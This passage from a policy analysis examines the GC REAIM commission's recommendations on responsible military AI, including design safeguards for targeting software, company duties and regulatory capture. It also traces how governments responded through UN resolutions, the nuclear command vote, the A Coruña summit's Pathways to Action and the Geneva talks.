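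Training leaves most of the burden on the officer, so the commission also describes four design techniques:

- Team design patterns divide the work so that humans make the morally significant decisions. People set goals for the AI and do not dictate each action.
- Enveloping, an idea from aviation safety, sets moral boundaries that the system cannot cross. A designer could block all proposals near hospitals, for example.
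- Defeaters are signals or outside evidence that let an operator question or override an output, such as a notice that the latest image is six hours old.
- Hard-choice flagging passes a decision to a human when no option is clearly better than the others.

For targeting, defeaters and envelopes look the most useful. A defeater gives a hurried officer a specific reason to stop. An envelope works even when the officer is not paying attention, if the map of hospitals is correct. Hard-choice flagging would fail in the bus case, because the software rates the bus as almost certainly a launcher and so would not flag the decision as a close call. Goal-setting is an awkward fit because a commander who tells the software to find launchers has not yet judged whether any particular strike is lawful. The commission reports no test results for any of the four.

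### Orders, incidents and retirement

GC REAIM wants armed forces to write the limits on AI into their existing rules of engagement, which set out when troops may use force, and standard operating procedures, which set out how to carry out routine tasks. The procedures for the targeting system would distinguish its intended uses from all others. If the system produced an unexpected output, the unit would investigate whether it had used the system correctly and then reconsider whether to keep using it. The system should also alert an operator to any unexpected situation that could threaten the lives of civilians or other protected people.

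This advice is at the soft end of the scale from hard to soft law that Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) described in a policy note for the commission. It becomes much stronger once a commander turns it into an order, because an army can discipline troops who disobey.

The commission says incident reports should cover malfunctions, odd behaviour and enemy interference, both as they happen and afterwards, as well as breaches of law or policy. Its proposed international incident repository would depend on these reports. It also says operators should have secure channels for reporting misuse, but it places these within the chain of command, so they would be of little help to an operator who wants to report a commander.

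After-action reviews assess how the system performed over a whole operation and what to change. For a targeting system, reviewers would compare what the software proposed and what officers approved with what was actually at the site. What was at the site is the hardest of these to establish. If nobody inspects it after a strike, a wrongly flagged target can be recorded as a success, and developers may later train the next version on that record.

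The report tells armed forces to plan early for retiring AI systems and to decide how far updates can keep an old system fit for its purpose. Disposal includes wiping data, dismantling hardware, retiring software and deciding which parts to reuse. Reuse needs as much care as the first deployment. For example, if border police take over software that an army built to find fighters, human rights law governs its use outside armed conflict and allows lethal force in far fewer situations than the law of armed conflict does. The army's original legal review would not cover this new use.

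### What companies should do

*Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (Khotcholava, 2026) points out that companies make the design choices that shape military AI systems long before those systems are deployed. GC REAIM asks companies to work with end users from early in development, test products under varied operating conditions and include legal and ethical experts in their teams. It says companies that make general-purpose AI should build safeguards against unlawful repurposing and find ways to track military reuse, which governments could use in their own monitoring. It also says developers should consider rules on what they disclose to clients about military and dual-use systems.

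Working with end users is probably the easiest of these requests, since it also improves the product. Tracking reuse is much harder. The commission's survey of military AI includes ChatBIT, an intelligence tool that researchers at a Chinese military academy built on Meta's Llama model. Anyone can download Llama, and Meta cannot see what people do with it on their own computers. A company that runs its model on its own servers could watch for military use, but armed forces will not want a supplier to read their queries.

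Disclosure to clients is more practical, and a ministry could require it in the contract. The buyer of the targeting system would need to know the false alarm rate and the mix of objects in the tests. The commission also wants clear ways for employees to raise ethical concerns, including doubts about whether a system is necessary. It does not say what should happen when managers ignore those concerns.

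The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is developing voluntary rules with companies. Its *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* would give companies a common baseline and show governments what responsible procurement looks like. UNIDIR launched it with the UN human rights office at the A Coruña summit in February 2026 and was still looking for collaborators afterwards (UNIDIR, 2026). Contributors, who include Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, do not have to endorse the result or commit to anything.

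GC REAIM had almost no members from companies when it wrote its guidance. UNIDIR is involving companies in writing its framework, which should produce rules that engineers can follow but also gives suppliers a say in the standards ministries will use to judge them.

SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun, addresses this danger. It describes a form of regulatory capture in which industry's involvement becomes undue influence over policies, norms and standards. States have stressed that they alone decide on governance, but Blanchard and Bruun argue that formal control does not guarantee independent decisions. In their view, officials must be able to set the terms on which companies take part and know enough to do so with authority.

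UNIDIR's process is exposed to this risk. UNIDIR acknowledges that some contributors chose not to appear on its public list, and it held a closed industry roundtable in A Coruña. Privacy can help companies talk honestly about failures, and SIPRI (2026) also held a closed dialogue between states and industry that September. But outsiders cannot check whether a supplier weakened a rule without knowing that the supplier was involved. GC REAIM's guidance has a similar weakness, because the commission asks companies to help create new technical standards but suggests no protection against capture.

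### Few thresholds and no enforcer

A defence ministry could adopt nearly all of the guidance for armed forces and companies and change very little, because very little of it comes with a number, a deadline or someone to enforce it. GC REAIM says states need thresholds for permitting or prohibiting particular uses, but proposes none. It does not say what error rate is too high or who may stop a deployment. Several items apply only "as appropriate", and operators should be able to contest the software's outputs only "when operationally viable".

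The commission kept its advice flexible so that every state could follow it "regardless of their individual starting points and priorities". A country buying its first maintenance software does not need a major power's test centre. A universal error limit would also make little sense, since a 2% error rate has very different consequences on a tank range and in a town.

The commission could have recommended minimum steps for every state, even though states have different starting points. It could have asked each one to set its own error limit before testing begins, name the person who can halt deployment, and keep a record of both decisions. A small force could do that about as easily as a large one.

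Secrecy makes it hard to check whether rules are being followed. GC REAIM cites Canada, which requires and publishes impact assessments for automated government systems, though generally not for military ones. Publishing the same details about targeting software could help an enemy deceive it. Inspectors or members of parliament with security clearance could read the audit trail instead, but the commission does not specify who outside the armed forces should have access.

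Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* takes a harder line. The campaign group says states should stop using national security as a blanket excuse to avoid regulation, and should demonstrate independent oversight of all military AI. It also wants a moratorium on AI for the use of force, including decision support, until there are international rules and safeguards. A moratorium would be as hard to verify as the commission's proposed incidents agreement. Independent oversight is easier to achieve because a parliament can impose it on its own armed forces without waiting for other states.

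## What governments did with the report

The early welcome for the report came mostly from people who had helped to produce it. The Dutch foreign and defence ministers, whose officials had commented on the draft, wrote the foreword. According to HCSS, Prime Minister Dick Schoof then announced the report at a UN Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, although the ministers told parliament that he had presented it to the General Assembly. Neither the foreword nor the announcement committed the Netherlands to any of the recommendations.

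The Dutch foreign and defence ministers told parliament about the commission's report in a letter in December 2025. The government's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament dated 12 December, responds to advice on AI from a different body, the Advisory Council on International Affairs. Its passage on military AI lists the REAIM summits, two UN resolutions and the Dutch chairmanship of the expert group on autonomous weapons, but not the commission's report. The cabinet acknowledged that the prospects for international rules were limited because some powers took little notice of such efforts, and it promised parliament a separate update on the military initiatives.

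### The launch at the UN

On 16 October 2025 the Dutch government, the commission and HCSS presented the report in New York, alongside the meetings of the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. Of the six speakers at the event, only Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, came from outside the commission and the governments that had run the REAIM summits.

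Nakamitsu said that responsibility by design deserved more attention from diplomats, and urged governments to consider which recommendations they could pursue at the UN. She called the report a strong foundation but said its real value would depend on the actions it inspired.

The ambassadors were more cautious. Robert in den Bosch, for the Netherlands, invited feedback on the report and pointed to a new Dutch draft resolution on military AI. Si-jin Song, for South Korea, called for responsible innovation and favoured a gradual approach involving many groups. The UN's account of the event records no promise from either to carry out a particular recommendation. Commissioner Michael Horowitz argued for a binding instrument on human control of nuclear weapons, while Giacomo Persi Paoli, one of the commission's experts, stressed steps that states could take domestically. Governments later took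 up far more of the domestic advice than of the nuclear proposal.

### Resolution 80/58 and its opponents

The Netherlands and South Korea had introduced their draft, A/C.1/80/L.46, two days before the launch. It followed up their 2024 resolution and mainly added three days of informal talks in Geneva. The Dutch government's *UNGA 1C80*, a statement to the First Committee, named the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI as the basis for the new discussions. Neither sponsor mentioned the commission's report when presenting the draft on the day of the vote, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. The Secretary-General's report did include an earlier paper by the commission among the contributions from civil society.

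The committee approved the draft on 6 November by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) lists the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The full General Assembly then adopted the draft as resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, dates the resolution to 1 December.

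The United States had voted for the 2024 version, but its delegation now warned that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. Klare linked this change in position to President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI.

Russia's representative called "responsible use" an exclusively Western concept with criteria unknown to humanitarian law, and objected to the draft's support for the REAIM summits, which Russia does not consider inclusive. Russia also thought the sponsors exaggerated the risks of military AI, and that the UN Disarmament Commission could hold the same talks at no extra cost. The UN secretariat had estimated that the Geneva meeting would cost about $78,000.

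Belarus and Iran said they would abstain. Belarus wanted clear definitions and preferred existing forums. Iran thought it premature to claim that international law fully applied to AI, and considered the word "responsible" too vague. India voted in favour but abstained on two paragraphs because it does not accept human rights obligations in armed conflict, according to *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025) from its Permanent Mission to the UN.

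These governments were explaining their votes on a resolution, not reviewing the commission's work. But Russia's and Iran's objections to the word "responsible" would also apply to the report, because the commission built its advice around that word. Iran's position also conflicts with the commission's view that existing law is a solid foundation. Better arguments in the report would probably not have persuaded these states.

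### The vote on nuclear command

The General Assembly also adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems. The text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) "demands" human control and oversight over all of these systems, with or without AI. This goes further than the commission's recommendation, which covered only the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

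The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary by Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu of RSIS, a research school in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China, India and Pakistan must therefore have abstained.

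France, the United Kingdom and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They did not withdraw that promise by voting against the resolution, since it covered much more than the final decision. But they are unlikely to sign a treaty on the subject soon, since they rejected even a non-binding demand from the General Assembly.

### The A Coruña summit

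Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. The organisers had planned it for the second half of 2025, and RSIS thinks the process lost some momentum because of the delay. By the end of the summit, 35 of the 85 states attending had endorsed the outcome document, Pathways to Action, according to Waldersee's Reuters report, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS counted 40 endorsements later that month, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 in July, still well below the totals for The Hague and Seoul.

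Pathways to Action, REAIM's text, has 28 paragraphs and is not legally binding. In paragraph 4, the endorsing states "take note" of the commission's report and its recommendations, and mention in particular responsibility by design, risk-based governance, and oversight and accountability throughout a system's life. In UN documents, "take note" implies neither approval nor disapproval. But the commission's report has its own paragraph, while the Secretary-General's report, the two UN resolutions on military AI and the talks on autonomous weapons share paragraph 3.

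Paragraph 9 is closer to adoption. It invites governments, companies and others to develop and promote a "responsible by design" approach, from the earliest planning stages to decommissioning. Much of the commission's practical advice also appears in some form:

- Staff should receive training before they use a system, and so should their commanders.
- Testers should tie each system to defined uses for which they have validated it. An army that followed this strictly could not test targeting software on a tank range and then use it in a town.
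- Armed forces should keep audit trails throughout a system's life and have ways to report incidents.
- Governments should consider risk assessments before deployment and update them as conditions change.
- Each government should consider naming a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer.

The last item is the easiest to check, because a government can publish the name. The audit trails are much harder, because the text has no rules on what they must contain or who may read them. Like the commission, the summit set no error limits or deadlines.

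### Who endorsed it, and why others did not

All six countries whose ministries commented on the commission's draft report are on the Spanish list. Reading the draft probably did not persuade them to endorse the text, since most were already involved in the summits. The commission had also met in South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, but none of the three countries endorsed the text. Of the 45 countries on the list, 31 are European, counting Armenia, Cyprus, Georgia and Turkey. Only four are African and three Latin American.

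This was the first REAIM outcome that neither the United States nor China endorsed. Waldersee's report includes no official explanation from either government. Delegates told her that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the dispute over Greenland, the war in Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the summit process and had been one of the commission's experts, thought some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than before.

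The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every government might be safer if all restrained their use of military AI, but each fears being the only one to do so. Brekelmans thought the speed of Russian and Chinese development made it more urgent both to build military AI and to use it responsibly. A government that reasons this way is unlikely to accept a limit that would put its own forces behind.

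Some observers blamed the new UN process for drawing support away from the summit. RSIS rejects that explanation because the Netherlands and South Korea led both efforts and meant the UN resolutions to bring REAIM's ideas to more states. Still, a government that has already voted for a UN resolution may see little to gain from endorsing a second, more demanding text.

A government could accept the commission's report and still decline to endorse the summit text, Pathways to Action, because of a single sentence. India, for example, is not on the Spanish list of endorsing states. Paragraph 8 of the text includes human rights law among the rules that apply to military AI, a position India had rejected at the UN three months earlier, though this may not be why it stayed off the list. States that endorsed the text only took note of the commission's recommendations and did not promise to follow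 them.

### From Geneva to a structured dialogue

The talks under resolution 80/58 took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, called them the first such gathering under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. Its forces had used the Maven Smart System, which is targeting software, to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April, and experts at the meeting cited the system as an example of military AI in use.

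Many participants worried that AI speeds up combat decisions, leaves people less time to judge and so makes civilian deaths and escalation more likely. They proposed responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia opposed any binding measure. Participants reached no consensus on what to do but largely agreed that more talks would be useful. Song suggested that states spend the following months considering what the General Assembly should do next.

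The Geneva meeting also eased the worry that companies and campaign groups would lose their place in the discussion if it moved to the UN. The resolution opened the talks to industry, academics and civil society as well as states. Privacy International delivered statements in three of the sessions, including one on proposals for new rules.

On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted a third Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI, with 171 states in favour. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website. This is the closest governments have come to the permanent dialogue the commission wanted, but it would meet the commission's request only if it led to regular meetings with a permanent host.

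Support for the UN resolutions has therefore grown while support for the summit texts has fallen. However, the 2025 resolution mainly committed states to three days of talks, while Pathways to Action contains detailed advice on what a defence ministry should do. Many governments seem willing to discuss military AI but not to endorse advice for their own forces.

The commission had largely left autonomous weapons to separate UN talks, which also made limited progress. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that in November states agreed to work on rules by 2028 but did not firmly commit to restricting the weapons. Russian opposition weakened the agreement. The Stop Killer Robots campaign has the support of far more governments in the General Assembly, where Russia has no veto, according to its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

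### Which recommendations states took up

According to RSIS, Pathways to Action includes two of the report's five core recommendations, those on law and on national policies, but omits the other three. The table also covers what happened at the UN and the commission's proposal for an agreement to prevent incidents.

| The commission's request | What states had done by early December 2026 | How far this goes |
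|---|---|---|
| Anchor military AI in ethics and international law | 45 states endorsed a text that restates the duty to comply with the law | Existing duties repeated, without detailed rules on unlawful uses |
| Agree that humans decide on nuclear use | 118 states voted for human control of nuclear command systems | No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, and Pathways to Action has no nuclear commitment |
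| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility | Pathways to Action covers training, testing, audit trails and chains of command | Advice that each state may follow or ignore |
| Establish a permanent dialogue | Three days of talks in Geneva, then a First Committee resolution providing for a structured dialogue | A start at the UN, but nothing in Pathways to Action |
| Develop an expert network | Pathways to Action encourages regional centres and knowledge-sharing hubs | Some of the same functions, without a central network |
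| Negotiate a binding agreement to prevent incidents | Pathways to Action suggests considering crisis-communication arrangements | No binding agreement |

RSIS is a little too strict about the expert network. Paragraph 24 of Pathways to Action encourages regional centres of excellence, exchanges of good practice and directories of contacts, which could do part of the network's work without a central hub. RSIS convincingly attributes the missing hub to governments' hesitation to create new international bodies, because they then have to pay for them.

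The commentary also suggests that the omitted recommendations may not have appealed to states. That is possible, but summit organisers have good reason to leave out anything that might deter states from signing. Even if many states supported the nuclear proposal, the organisers could have dropped it to secure the signatures of France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, three nuclear-armed states on the eventual list of endorsers.

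### What the report changed

The UN process began before the commission published its report. The General Assembly had adopted its first resolution on military AI nine months earlier, and the sponsors introduced the second only three weeks after the report came out. The Geneva talks and the 2026 resolution continued a step-by-step plan that the Netherlands and South Korea were already following. The commission may have strengthened the case for a lasting dialogue, but the Secretary-General had recommended something similar earlier in 2025.

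The clearest sign of the report's influence is the phrase "responsible by design". The states at A Coruña credited the commission with this emphasis in paragraph 4, then used the phrase in paragraph 9 and, like the report, insisted on starting at the planning stage. It is fairly likely that the phrase came from the report.

The paragraphs on testing and training are weaker evidence of the commission's influence. The 2024 Seoul Blueprint already covered reliable systems, accountability and human involvement, and Pathways to Action describes itself as a way to put the earlier summit texts into practice. An experienced official could have written most of these paragraphs without reading the commission's report. The evidence would be stronger if states had adopted the commission's more distinctive proposals, but they adopted neither the incidents agreement nor the central network.

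Some influence may have come through people involved in both the commission and the diplomacy. The Dutch foreign ministry was behind the commission, the summits and the UN resolutions, and Afina worked on both the commission's report and the A Coruña process. These people could have carried ideas from the report into diplomatic texts without citing it, or from diplomacy into the report. Public documents rarely show which came first.

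Evidence of change inside armed forces is harder to find. No defence ministry is known to have rewritten its rules because of the report, but much of this work is secret, and a little over a year is a short time for a military to change how it buys and tests software.

### The next summit and the commission's successors

The A Coruña summit ended without naming a next host, but paragraph 28 of Pathways to Action addresses "upcoming REAIM hosts", so the drafters evidently expected more meetings. Kenya is a plausible next host, since its defence ministry commented on the commission's draft and the country endorsed Pathways to Action. In June 2026 the technology site TechCabal published *The global debate over AI warfare is coming to Nairobi* (Ndege, 2026), but it is not confirmed that this refers to the fourth REAIM summit. RSIS argues that any further summit should work on putting limits into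 practice rather than produce a fourth outcome document.

The commission has no known successor. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research, where Persi Paoli and Afina work, does the most similar work. Besides its voluntary framework for companies, the institute published *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* in October 2026, which covers the technical, legal and political questions a state faces when it writes a strategy for AI in security and defence. The guidelines would help governments with the national policies that the commission recommended, but the 2023 Hague summit had already called for such strategies, and the institute has its own reasons to work on them.
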